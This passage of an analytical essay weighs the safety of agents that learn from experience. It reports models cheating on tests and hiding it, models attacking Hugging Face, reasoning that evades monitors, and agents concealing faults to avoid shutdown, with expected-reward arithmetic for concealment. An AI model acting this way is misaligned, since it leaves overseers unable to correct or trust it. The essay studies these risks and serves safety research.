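METR doesn't consider any of these figures a reliable measure of the model's ability. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which suggests that it cheated every time it tried them. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own documentation for the model also describes instances of cheating on tasks.

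These results point to a risk in Silver and Sutton's proposal, because a software test is close to what they mean by a grounded reward and the model still found ways to pass without doing the work. A grounded reward removes the errors of human prejudgement, but an agent can still exploit differences between what the reward measures and the actual goal.

METR was mainly testing the model's abilities, and it didn't establish why the model cheated. Reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic tests is a likely cause, since it rewards any solution that passes, but METR's results don't isolate its effect. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The evaluation wasn't fully independent, because OpenAI had to approve the published account, though METR says it didn't change any of its conclusions as a result.

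Cheating on a software test is also far less serious than forcing someone to exercise or seizing control of a reward signal. But METR reported that the model sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, and other researchers have studied whether a model that learns to hack rewards goes on to misbehave in other ways.

GPT-5.6 Sol, like other leading language models, first learned from human text. This pretraining didn't stop it from cheating and may even have helped, since the internet contains a lot of text about how software tests work. An agent that had learned without human data would have to discover ways to cheat on its own, but it would also lack any reluctance to cheat that a model can pick up from people.

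## Could people notice and correct an agent that goes wrong?

An agent that has learned to cheat does limited harm if people notice in time and can correct it. Silver and Sutton concede that their approach could make this harder. A chatbot's user can read each answer before acting on it, but an agent that works alone for months towards a distant goal gives people fewer chances to step in. Silver and Sutton say this calls for "a high bar of trust and responsibility". They also say that moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret. The other risks they list include job losses and misuse, and they think long-running autonomous agents could make misuse worse.

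In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton accept that learning from experience will increase some safety risks, and say that a safe transition needs more research. They also claim it has safety benefits. An agent could change its behavior when it upsets people, and people could correct a bad reward by trial and error. Physical experiments also take time, which could slow AI's self-improvement.

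### Noticing distress

A system that has stopped learning may carry on as before when the world changes. Silver and Sutton mention a critical piece of hardware that fails, a pandemic that alters how people live, and a discovery that sets off rapid technological change. An agent that learns from experience could work around the broken part or adjust to the new conditions. Perhaps even more important, in their view, the agent could recognise when its behaviour was causing concern or distress and change it.

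Continued learning would help an agent correct ordinary mistakes. A language model with fixed weights can apologise to an annoyed user, but it may repeat the mistake in the next conversation. A health agent that kept learning could learn that its early-morning reminders were unwelcome and stop sending them.

But an agent can recognise distress without having any reason to reduce it. To give it a reason, its reward has to penalise distress, and Byrnes pointed out that the agent could then also earn more reward by suppressing the signs of distress.

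Another difficulty is that Silver and Sutton want agents to accept short-term drawbacks for long-term benefits, so an agent can't treat every complaint as a reason to stop. A user with sore legs may need encouragement or may have an injury. The agent has to learn which complaints to override, and while it is learning it will sometimes carry on when it should have stopped. Other harms cause no distress until it is too late, such as a diet that slowly damages the kidneys while the person feels well for years.

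### Correcting the paperclip maker

Silver and Sutton use a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to illustrate how a bad reward could be corrected. In it, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible uses up all of Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton argue that if user feedback could adjust the reward function, signs of human concern would change the AI's goal before that happened. They compare this with the way people set goals for each other and revise them when someone games the system. They add that neither process guarantees perfect alignment.

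Silver expanded on the example in the DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes. He said that if a system meant to support human well-being made so many paperclips that people became distressed, it would switch to optimising a different combination of measurements. He thought some version of this might be safer than today's AI because it could adapt, but he said, "We're not there yet."

Trial and error works only if people correct the agent before the damage is irreversible. If an agent were using 1% of the world's steel when people first became concerned, and its use doubled every month, it would be using all of it within seven months.

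| Months after people become concerned | Share of the world's steel |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 6 | 64% |
| 7 | All of it |

A user who gave weekly feedback would have more than 25 chances to correct the reward before the steel ran out, but governments that took a year to agree on a response would have none. Trial and error should work well for most faults, which grow more slowly than this or do less damage.

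People must also be able to change the agent's reward even if the agent resists. The comparison with human goal-setting is less reassuring here, because a salesperson who finds a loophole in a bonus scheme has a reason not to tell the manager. The manager often finds out anyway, since the salesperson leaves records and has colleagues who may talk. An agent much more capable than its supervisors might be harder to catch.

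### The time that experiments take

A new drug needs trials on patients, however quickly an AI designs it. Silver and Sutton think such delays may act as "a natural brake" on the pace of AI self-improvement. The brake is stronger when more of the work is physical. If AI made everything except the physical experiments in a 100-week project ten times faster, the project would still take at least as long as those experiments.

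| Physical experiments | Other work, before and after | New total | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 weeks | 60 weeks, then 6 | 46 weeks | 2.2 times |
| 5 weeks | 95 weeks, then 9.5 | 14.5 weeks | 6.9 times |
| None | 100 weeks, then 10 | 10 weeks | 10 times |

Drug development is like the top row, while improving an AI system is closer to the bottom row because it consists mostly of writing programs and running experiments on computers. Those experiments take time too, but a developer can often shorten them by using more chips. So the brake would slow medical progress much more than it would slow AI self-improvement, where Silver and Sutton hope it will help.

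It weakens further if an agent does most of its learning in simulation, as Ineffable plans. The materials simulator in Silver and Sutton's example would let an agent learn without waiting for a laboratory test. Someone would eventually have to make the material to find out whether the simulator was right, but an agent could become very capable before then.

### When the agent can foresee the fix

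Developers already correct reinforcement learning agents by trial and error. They train the agent and watch what it does. If it does the wrong thing, they turn it off, change the reward function or the training environment, and try again. For the boat that circled in the lagoon, they could remove the targets or give points for passing markers along the course. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop", and he expects it to keep working for some time.

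He thinks it will fail once an agent can plan well enough to anticipate the correction. The agent would then plan around being switched off, as it would any other obstacle. It might behave well for as long as its developers could stop it, and they would conclude that nothing was wrong.

An invented case shows how much an agent could gain by this. It earns a reward of 1 a day and could run for 1,000 days. It also has a fault, and if it does nothing to hide the fault, there is a 50% chance that its operators will notice and stop it at the end of day 10. Its expected reward is then

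fault in the open: 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 10 = 505

fault concealed: 1,000

The agent gains 495 by hiding the fault. If it cared only about today, it would earn 1 whether or not it hid the fault, so it would gain nothing by hiding it. An agent that looks N days ahead gains 0.5 × (N − 10) from hiding the fault when N is greater than 10, or 10 over a month and about 178 over a year. The long-term planning that would make a health agent useful therefore also gives it more reason to hide its mistakes.

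This assumes that concealment always works. If there is a probability q that the operators see through it and stop the agent on day 10 anyway, concealment earns

1,000 − 990q

This is more than 505 only when q is below 0.5. A clumsy agent with a q of 0.9 would expect 109 from hiding the fault, so it does better by leaving the fault visible. A skilful agent with a q of 0.1 would expect 901, so it does better by hiding it. Two agents with the same goal can therefore behave in opposite ways. This fits Byrnes's prediction that profitable agents would eventually "flip rather sharply" into a threat to humanity's existence.

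The agent would have less reason to hide things from its operators if they changed its reward instead of stopping it, and if it expected to receive as much reward afterwards. It would also have to value the new reward as highly as the old one, which Silver and Sutton's sketch doesn't ensure.

Byrnes's argument also makes the agent's ability to notice distress look less reassuring. To change course when people become concerned, an agent has to predict what will concern them. It would need the same predictions to hide things from people, and its goal would determine how it used those predictions. An agent that kept learning while in use would also have a long record to learn from, including every time someone had corrected it.

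Byrnes thinks it is a bad plan to rely on unplugging any agent that tries something dangerous, because that would put people in a contest with hostile agents that kept getting more competent and more creative.

### Will early faults be a warning?

The obvious reply to Byrnes is that the problem will show up first in weaker agents. A clumsy agent has no good reason to hide its fault, but it may overestimate its chances of success and try to hide it anyway. Developers would then catch it and learn how to prevent such behaviour before agents became good at it.

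Events in 2026 give this reply some support, although OpenAI made the changes described below only after its models had attacked another company. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol concealing some of its misbehaviour. In July, several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being told to. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has since strengthened its safeguards, paused some internal training and held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

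Byrnes answers that developers may train away the warning signs without fixing the cause. He expects them to congratulate themselves on solving the problem and go back to building more capable agents. As evidence, he cites how little alarm followed earlier signs, such as the death threats from Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

Suppose developers discover that an AI fitness coach has been sending its users false progress reports, and they penalise every false report they find. The penalties might teach the coach to report honestly, or to report honestly only when someone is likely to check. A month of checks that found no false reports wouldn't help the developers work out which it had learned, because the coach would pass those checks in either case. To find out, they would need a check that the coach didn't expect.

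Fixing faults can still help. Many have simple causes, such as a tracker that counts steps wrongly, and repairing the cause removes the fault. Some of OpenAI's changes also didn't depend on what its models had learned, such as cutting its training systems off from the internet, which limits the damage a model can do whatever its goals are. Byrnes's objection is strongest when developers train an agent not to show a fault and then take the fault's absence as evidence that the agent is safe.

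### Testing an agent that keeps changing

Developers usually test a language model before release and then leave its weights alone, so the model that people use is the one the testers examined. An agent that keeps learning begins to differ from the tested version on its first day of use. Suppose each week of learning has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault. The chance of at least one such fault within a year is

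1 − 0.99⁵² ≈ 41%

Even a perfect test before release would not lower this figure. If the developer repeated the test every four weeks and fixed whatever it found, the chance that an agent had a fault at any given time would stay below about 4%. But this would be expensive if every user had a separate copy, as Javed would prefer, because each copy would learn different things and need its own test. Repeated testing would also work only if the agent behaved the same way in tests as elsewhere.

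Tests of a fixed model are incomplete too, because people will use it in situations the testers never tried, and it can adapt to what it reads within a conversation. But when someone finds a fault, the developer can usually reproduce it and withdraw that version. A fault in an agent that keeps learning might depend on months of experience with one user. Going back to an earlier version might remove the fault, but would also erase everything useful the agent had learned since.

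Such an agent would fit awkwardly with OpenAI's current precautions, which differ between training and use. During training, when the company is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on isolation and monitoring. Once people start using the model, it relies more on alignment itself. It also believes that developers should train frontier models without live internet access, given the current state of alignment research and internet security.

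Silver and Sutton's agent would keep training while in use, connected to its users' devices and acting on the world through computers. A developer could train it in isolation first, but under OpenAI's rule it would have to stop learning before it went online, so it would lose the continual learning that Silver and Sutton consider essential.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

An agent can behave well for bad reasons, so it would help to know its reasons. With a language model, a second AI system can read the chain of thought and flag anything suspicious. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe this as a useful but fragile opportunity for safety. The paper's 41 authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They note that when a model exploits a flaw in its reward function, the plan often appears explicitly in its reasoning,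 in phrases such as "Let's hack". A monitor that reads the reasoning can therefore catch misbehaviour that it might miss if it watched only the model's actions.

A model may write down its reasoning out of habit or because it has to. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. If a task takes more sequential steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person might do long multiplication on paper. Korbak and colleagues expect many of the most serious kinds of misbehaviour to need such extended reasoning, because they involve planning ahead and avoiding detection. A habit of writing down reasoning gives weaker protection, because training can change it.

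Even when a model has to write things down, people may not understand what it writes, because it could in principle give words completely different meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models use language much as people do because they learned to in pretraining. An agent that had never learned from human text would lack this tendency. It might still need to store intermediate results somewhere, but it would have no reason to store them in English.

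Silver and Sutton, who expect agents to move beyond human language, note that AlphaProof already proves theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. This is harmless there because Lean checks every step, so the reasons for choosing a step don't matter. No such program can check whether a health agent has recommended a medicine for the right reasons.

Reinforcement learning can also make reasoning less readable, even in a model that started with human text. Training that rewards only the final answer does not penalize unclear reasoning. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained this way, often mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. For its successor, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced the model's accuracy. This is a mild case, since a bilingual reader could still follow much of R1-Zero's reasoning. But Korbak and colleagues warn that models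 could drift further from readable language as developers scale up this kind of training.

Rewarding a model for readable or harmless-looking reasoning may make the text a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. Korbak and colleagues think a milder version of this could happen even if developers never reward the reasoning directly. If developers use the reasoning to find and fix flaws in their training tasks, then over many rounds they may favour models whose reasoning reveals less. Byrnes has a similar worry about warning signs.

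### Is reasoning becoming harder to monitor?

In March 2026, the evidence looked encouraging. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a test of whether a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. One task was to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the chain of thought. A model that can't follow such an instruction would probably also have trouble disguising a harmful plan. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives success rates from 0.1% to 36.1% across more than 13 models, most below 10%. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers reduced this ability more than tenfold.

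OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

OpenAI points out that these results come largely from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring, and it considers Astra better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Better behaviour would explain this, but if the flags depended partly on reading the model's reasoning, so would reasoning that revealed less. OpenAI's other alignment tests, which also favoured Astra, are therefore important for telling the two explanations apart.

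In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined what might be causing the change. The researchers measured how well models reason without a chain of thought, and how well they can control what they write in one. Models that had become better at predicting text in pretraining could do more without a chain of thought, and some changes to the network's design had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could increase models' control over their chains of thought. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

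The finding about reinforcement learning seems to contradict the one from March, so the effect of reinforcement learning may depend on the kind of training or the model. If it does tend to increase control, that is a problem for Silver and Sutton, who want far more reinforcement learning than today's models receive. Evidence for the broader trend also comes from outside OpenAI. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reported in December that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening (AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026)).

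Astra's design also lets it do some reasoning without words. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, explains that it uses a technique called recurrent depth, which passes information through the same block of layers several times before the model writes anything. This lets a model take more steps in sequence without a written chain of thought, which weakens one of the main reasons to expect its reasoning to be visible. Developers have a strong commercial motive to use recurrent depth, because studies have found that it can match an ordinary transformer's performance with 50% to 90% less computing power.

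Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several of his colleagues replied that the company had limited the use of recurrent depth to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder, but for reasons that don't depend on such design changes. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, answered that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning.

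Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought had been one of the only ways to piece together what happened in the Hugging Face attack. If an agent had reasoned in its own language, investigators would have had a record of what it did but much less evidence of why.

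## What safety does human data provide, and what would be lost without it?

An agent that had never learned from human text would be harder to understand, and it might also have less regard for people. Critics of Silver and Sutton's proposal think human data is the main source of a language model's decency. They argue that a pretrained model mostly behaves decently because it reproduces what people do, and people mostly behave decently. In their view, an agent that learned only from reward would lack this source of decency and would treat people well only when that increased its reward.

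Such an agent could still be polite and useful for years. In *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (2026), Byrnes compares this to choosing someone to work or live with. People try hard to find out whether a partner is really kind or is acting kindly for some advantage, because the advantage may disappear.

### How an observation becomes behaviour

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes traces the decency of language models to an odd feature of pretraining, which is that the model writes what it predicts will come next. If it has learned that the next letter is probably "a", it writes "a". So if people in the training text usually give strangers honest directions, the model usually will too, without having to want to be honest or to be like people.

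A robot that learns from experience has no such shortcut. When it watches someone pick up a cup, it receives images, but its own actions are motor commands. It can become very good at predicting the images without becoming any more likely to pick up a cup. Byrnes says the human brain also separates perception from action, since hearing a word is different from moving the mouth to say it. People do imitate each other, but only when they want to. Someone may take up skateboarding because a person they admire does it, or avoid it because a person they despise does.

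He gives the example of seeing a man called Ahmed in a queue for ice cream. An observer with no social instincts learns that Ahmed wants ice cream, that he gets it after a few minutes and that nobody minds him standing there. The observer now knows how to get ice cream, but has no reason to join the queue unless they already want some. Most people, however, want to fit in and follow norms for their own sake, so seeing Ahmed wait his turn gives them some sense that they should wait too, especially if they like him.

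The same observer might see someone push in, get ice cream sooner and be shouted at. Whether the observer then pushed in would depend on how much the shouting mattered to them. Understanding other people better wouldn't change this, because someone can understand what others want without caring about them, as a hunter can with an animal. For the same reason, Byrnes rejects the assumption that an agent that gains by cooperating in 95% of situations will also cooperate in the other 5%.

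This is a good account of what pretraining adds, but an agent that acts in the world could gain the same thing. A person and a computer-using agent both click and type, so developers can train the agent to predict what a person would click or type, then use those predictions as its actions. AlphaStar started from human games in much the same way. An agent loses this source of decency when its developers choose not to have it imitate people.

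### Why Byrnes expects ruthlessness

Byrnes set out his argument in full in February 2026, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). He uses "ruthless sociopath" to mean an AI that would lie, cheat and steal whenever doing so benefited it, and wouldn't care whether anyone lived or died. He writes the essay as a conversation with an invented optimist, who objects that neither people nor language models are like this.

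Byrnes argues that an AI that could found a company and run it for years would be choosing actions it would almost never find at random, and he thinks only two explanations of how it finds them work in practice. One is imitation, in which the AI does what a skilled person would do. The other is consequentialism, in which the AI has preferences about the future and searches for actions that will satisfy them.

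A search of this kind considers every action that would work, including ones no decent person would take. Byrnes says such a search turns innocent goals into frightening ones. For example, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying", and a wish for someone to be happy may become a plan to drug them. He argues that developers have to make a deliberate effort to prevent this.

In his later FAQ, Byrnes adds that an agent can be dangerous without pursuing one goal obsessively or perfectly. An AI that wanted a mixture of paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be no safer than one that wanted only paperclips, because it would still lack any concern for people.

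The argument doesn't apply to language models as long as they get their abilities mainly from imitation, which Byrnes believes they do. But he doesn't think imitation can lead to superintelligence. He thinks either developers will give language models the full power of consequentialism, or a different kind of AI will surpass those models. He expects the second, but in both cases he predicts a ruthless AI unless someone finds a technical solution first.

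One reader disputed this in the comments, arguing that a language model might learn to pursue goals through reinforcement learning and still keep the human-like values it started with. In reply, Byrnes imagined millions of language models sealed in a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years, where they have to invent new sciences as people did. They would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, he argues, errors would build up until the whole system failed. If they instead kept the ideas that worked, consequentialism would guide their development, and the influence of the original human text would gradually fade.

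The reader replied that people pursue goals when they invent things and don't lose their social instincts, so an AI that imitated people closely enough might not lose them either. Byrnes is probably right that a long process of selecting what works would reduce the influence of the starting point. But he hasn't shown that it would remove human values as quickly as outdated human beliefs. A dislike of lying often doesn't get in the way of an invention as a false belief about physics does.

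His claim that language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation also looks weaker now. Reinforcement learning greatly improved R1-Zero's mathematics, even if some of the gain came from skills the model already had. Developers have since used much more of this training, so today's leading models are an early test of how extensive reinforcement learning affects behavior learned from human data.

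### People are also products of reward

Human brains also learn from reward, and most people care about at least some other people. Byrnes agrees, and goes further than many of his opponents in saying that the brain chooses actions purely through reinforcement learning and planning.

Byrnes attributes human kindness to unusual features of the brain's reward function. *Social drives 2*, a discussion of his work, names two of them, Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Roughly, people find it rewarding when others are happy and when others approve of them. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people have innate social drives. He doesn't think a good upbringing can replace them, since some sociopaths grow up in loving families. He also says psychologists who tried to teach sociopaths to care about others accidentally taught them to fake empathy better.

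Nobody designed these drives, so AI might also become kind without anyone designing it to be. Groups of early humans whose members cared about each other may have done better than other groups, and competition between AI systems might have a similar effect. Byrnes replies that evolution tried an enormous number of reward functions. Developers can't afford millions of large training runs, so they write the reward function themselves and adjust only a few numbers in it by trial and error. If none of the reward functions they try produces a kind AI, there will be no kind AI for competition to favor.

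Oh, Silver and their colleagues discovered a learning rule through a small search of this kind, but their search selected for high scores. A search for kindness would need environments in which real kindness did better than a convincing imitation. AI systems may also have less need for kindness than early humans did. Byrnes points out that they could cooperate by copying themselves, agreeing to contracts they could verify, or designing a joint successor.

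Humans are evidence that learning from reward can produce decency, but they learned it with the help of a reward function that nobody knows how to reproduce. Their example doesn't show that an agent rewarded for exam results or step counts would learn to care about anyone.

### Does training text change how a model behaves?

If a model's conduct comes from its training text, different text should produce different conduct. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four language models on text that differed in its coverage of AI. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on about 550 billion tokens. One trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most documents about AI or about evil non-human characters such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

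The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. Other language models wrote these documents in styles such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. The documents described AI systems in high-stakes situations. In one set the AI behaved badly, and in the other it behaved well, often after considering the harmful option and rejecting it.

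Tice and colleagues then asked each model 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in about two-thirds of the questions. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful answer.

| Training text about AI | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
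|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, which extended to situations the documents hadn't described. But the model trained on ordinary text did only a little better than a model answering at random, which would choose the harmful option half the time. This is weak support for the idea that human text alone makes a model decent. The result may partly reflect the models' small size, since a model that doesn't fully understand a question can't show good judgement in answering it.

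The effect persisted after all four models learned to follow instructions and then trained on preferences between answers. With a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose earlier training included good examples chose the harmful answer 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Even the model whose earlier training included bad examples did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that training may remove bad behaviour more easily when a model has already seen a lot of it.

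Developers could use this method without restarting pretraining. When the researchers added good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining, the final model chose the harmful answer 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they added them throughout. The good examples lowered average scores on standard ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

The main limitation in applying this evidence to Silver and Sutton's proposal is that Tice and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. They also tested which answer a model would pick, and that may differ from what a capable agent would do over several days of work.

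A model can also pick up a whole character from text. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), by Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model synthetic documents about a type of AI that tries to please reward models, including a list of its typical habits. They then trained the model to show some of those habits, and it adopted the others as well. Developers might therefore be able to train a few good traits that are easy to check and get others with them. But training a model in one bad habit could also bring out a bad character.

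### What reinforcement learning does to inherited conduct

Developers often penalise a language model for drifting from its earlier self during reinforcement learning. Suppose a model can either cheat on a task or do it honestly. With the usual measure of distance, the policy that maximises reward minus the penalty has

odds of cheating after training = odds before × e^(extra reward for cheating / β)

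where β is the strength of the penalty. If cheating earns 1 more than honest work, the formula gives these results.

| Chance of cheating before training | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 99.3% | More than 99.9% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 1.5% | 69% |

A model that starts out reluctant to cheat stays more honest than one with no preference, but this protection is limited. With a β of 0.1, even a model that originally cheated once in 10,000 attempts would end up cheating most of the time. If cheating earned no extra reward, the odds of cheating wouldn't change. So good behavior learned from human data should last where it doesn't reduce the model's reward, and weaken where it does.

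The formula treats each choice separately, but training on one task can change how a model behaves on others. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which had learned to cheat on the company's coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom at AISI tried to reproduce the result with four openly available models. They trained the models on hard programming problems and left three loopholes in the tests. One loophole let a program pass by exiting before the tests ran. In one version, the researchers described the loopholes in the prompt and told the models not to use them. In another, the models had learned about the loopholes from about 70,000 synthetic documents.

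With the prompt, all four models learned to cheat under most settings. With only the documents, two of the four did. Models that learned to cheat sometimes also misbehaved seriously in other situations. In a test that gave models a chance to frame a colleague, one model did so 65% of the time. But its average rate of misbehaviour across all the tests was 12.8%, and the other runs that learned to cheat from documents averaged between 5.7% and 10%. The documents themselves caused part of this misbehaviour, since they increased misalignment in two of the models before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic hadn't seen that effect in its own model.

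These results confirm that misalignment can spread from cheating, but the effect seems to vary a lot between models and tests. Golechha and colleagues suspect that it depends on how a model understands itself. A model may generalise from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". To do that, it has to associate cheating with being bad, an association it gets from human text. An agent that had never read human text couldn't generalise in this way, though it might still develop a broad habit of exploiting its rewards.

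If this explanation is right, telling a model that cheating is acceptable should stop the misbehaviour from spreading. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) includes one such prompt, a request to cheat whenever possible because this will help developers find weaknesses in their training tasks. The model still learns to cheat, but it has less reason to conclude that it is a bad character.

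Anthropic found that this worked. Golechha and colleagues got less clear results on one of their smaller models, and on two tests they saw the most misalignment with prompts of this kind. *Shallow Beliefs* reports that fine-tuning a model on synthetic documents doesn't give the same protection. Tice and colleagues also found that their good examples didn't prevent emergent misalignment. The best protection may therefore be to remove the loopholes, but an agent acting in the real world will meet many that its developers never thought of.

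Golechha and colleagues saw less misalignment when they used a stronger penalty for drifting, but the model more often wrote out an apparently honest attempt at the problem and then cheated. This suggests that a model can keep the appearance of its earlier behavior better than it keeps the behavior itself. They compared only a few runs, however, so the pattern may not be general.

Hubinger is more worried about training models on long tasks, such as running a business for years, which developers had barely begun to do when he wrote in late 2025. He considers most current models fairly well aligned, and thinks a modest amount of reinforcement learning mainly brings out a character the model already has from pretraining. But money, influence and staying in operation would all help a model succeed at running a business, so the training would reward it for seeking them. He expects enough of this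 training to produce a coherent agent with long-term goals of its own.

If such an agent behaved well to hide its goals, training based on results would no longer change those goals. In early 2024, Hubinger gave his estimates of the main dangers.

| Source of misalignment | Chance that it proves catastrophic |
|---|---|
| Pretraining alone | 5–10%, later lowered to 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning that brings out a bad character | 10–15% |
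| Reinforcement learning on long-term tasks in the world | 20–25% |

These are one researcher's judgements, and no experiment could have produced them. But his ranking of training methods by safety matters here because Silver and Sutton want to reduce the role of the training he considers safest and greatly expand the kind he considers most dangerous.

### Human text as a hazard

Human text also contains lies, scams, advice on manipulating people and many stories about AI systems that turn against their makers. Tice and colleagues found that removing most of the text about AI reduced the rate of harmful answers from 45% to 31%, which suggests that some of this material does harm.

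Byrnes accepts that imitation has dangers of its own. In *Four LLM loss functions, four flavors of LLM misalignment* (2026), he matches each method of training language models with a typical way of going wrong. He notes that he relies on other people's reports, because language models aren't his main field.

| What the model learns to do | Typical failure | His example |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate human text | Human vices such as jealousy and spite | Microsoft's Bing chatbot |
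| Win people's approval | Flattery | GPT-4o |
| Pass an automatic check | Doing whatever passes, whether or not anyone wanted it | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Win another model's approval | Trickery | Models that overstate what they have achieved |

In 2023, the Bing chatbot tried to persuade the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife. Byrnes attributes this to imitation, since the chatbot's training data contained plenty of human jealousy and, as far as he knows, it was trained without reinforcement learning. One reader objected that this doesn't explain why it behaved so much worse than other models of the time. The objection seems right. Human text makes such behaviour possible, but it contains far more ordinary conversation than threats, so something else must have made the threats so common.

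Imitation is also only as safe as what the model imitates. Byrnes points out that a model trained to copy the recorded work of a ruthless agent can become ruthless itself, even without a reward. Developers already train models on text written by other models. If those models have learned to cheat, models trained on their output may learn to cheat too, and pretraining will become a less reliable way to instill decent behavior as more of the data comes from AI.

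Imitation can also hide a model's motives. A model trained on a great deal of kind and honest writing can produce more of it, whatever is driving its behaviour. Hubinger expects this problem to get worse. The misaligned characters in today's models are mostly easy to spot, and he thinks they come largely from fiction about AI. As models get better at prediction, they could also get better at playing a superintelligent AI realistically, including one that conceals its aims. Reinforcement learning would favour such a character if the character did better at the task.

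An agent that had never read human text might be easier to catch at first. But if it spent months with its users, it would learn what they believe and what they check, just as the observer learns from Ahmed.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues argued in 2025 that an AI can become harmful by imitating people as well as by maximising reward. They are right that human data doesn't guarantee safety, but that doesn't make the two dangers equal. People have thousands of years of experience with human vices, and have laws and habits for dealing with them. They have much less experience with intelligent agents that have no social instincts.

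Some researchers also doubt that an AI has to resemble people to be safe. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that people find it harder to predict how less human-like motives will apply in new situations. But it argues that today's systems already cope well with such situations, possibly because of quite alien drives, and that this is somewhat reassuring. If a complicated mixture of strange drives can produce good behaviour, human-like ones may not be essential. This is a reasonable point about language models, but it is less reassuring about agents trained without human data, because all the systems it uses as evidence were first trained on human text.

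### How much would each kind of agent lose?

A language model that gets some reinforcement learning after training on human data keeps most of what it learned from that data. It usually remains helpful and honest in ordinary conversation, where it would gain little from behaving differently. The losses appear on tasks where cheating earns reward, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol, and they can spread beyond those tasks. Developers can limit the damage by closing loopholes, adding good examples to the training text and perhaps changing the prompts they use in training. The evidence is strongest for these models, and it suggests that human data provides real but incomplete protection.

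An agent that starts from pretraining but learns mostly from experience could lose much more. Its early conduct might survive in situations its rewards never affected, such as how it greets a user. That conduct would be under the most pressure to change where the stakes were highest, for example when the agent could gain money or avoid being switched off. The agent might even be more dangerous at first than one never trained on human text, because it would still know from that text how to persuade and deceive people. Nobody has published a long enough experiment to show whether its inherited values would fade faster than that knowledge. The answer probably depends on how often honesty reduces the agent's reward.

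An agent trained without human text would not inherit human decency, but it would also start without human vices, stories about hostile AI or ready-made knowledge of how to manipulate people. Any concern for others would have to come from its reward function or from what it learned in training, and Silver and Sutton's sketch doesn't explain how either would produce it. AlphaZero has no concern for people, but this is harmless because all it can do is choose moves in board games. No developer appears to have tested a general agent of this kind, so Byrnes's prediction that it would be ruthless rests on theory and on the behaviour of much narrower systems, and any claim that it would be safe is equally untested.

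## What have these researchers said about AI succeeding humanity?

Control over the future could pass from people to AI agents if the agents became far more capable. Researchers call this AI succession, a term that also covers a future run by people who have augmented their minds with AI. Sutton thinks succession is inevitable and encourages people to welcome it. Silver has supported a public call to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction, and his paper with Sutton doesn't endorse succession.

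Four attitudes to succession are easy to confuse.

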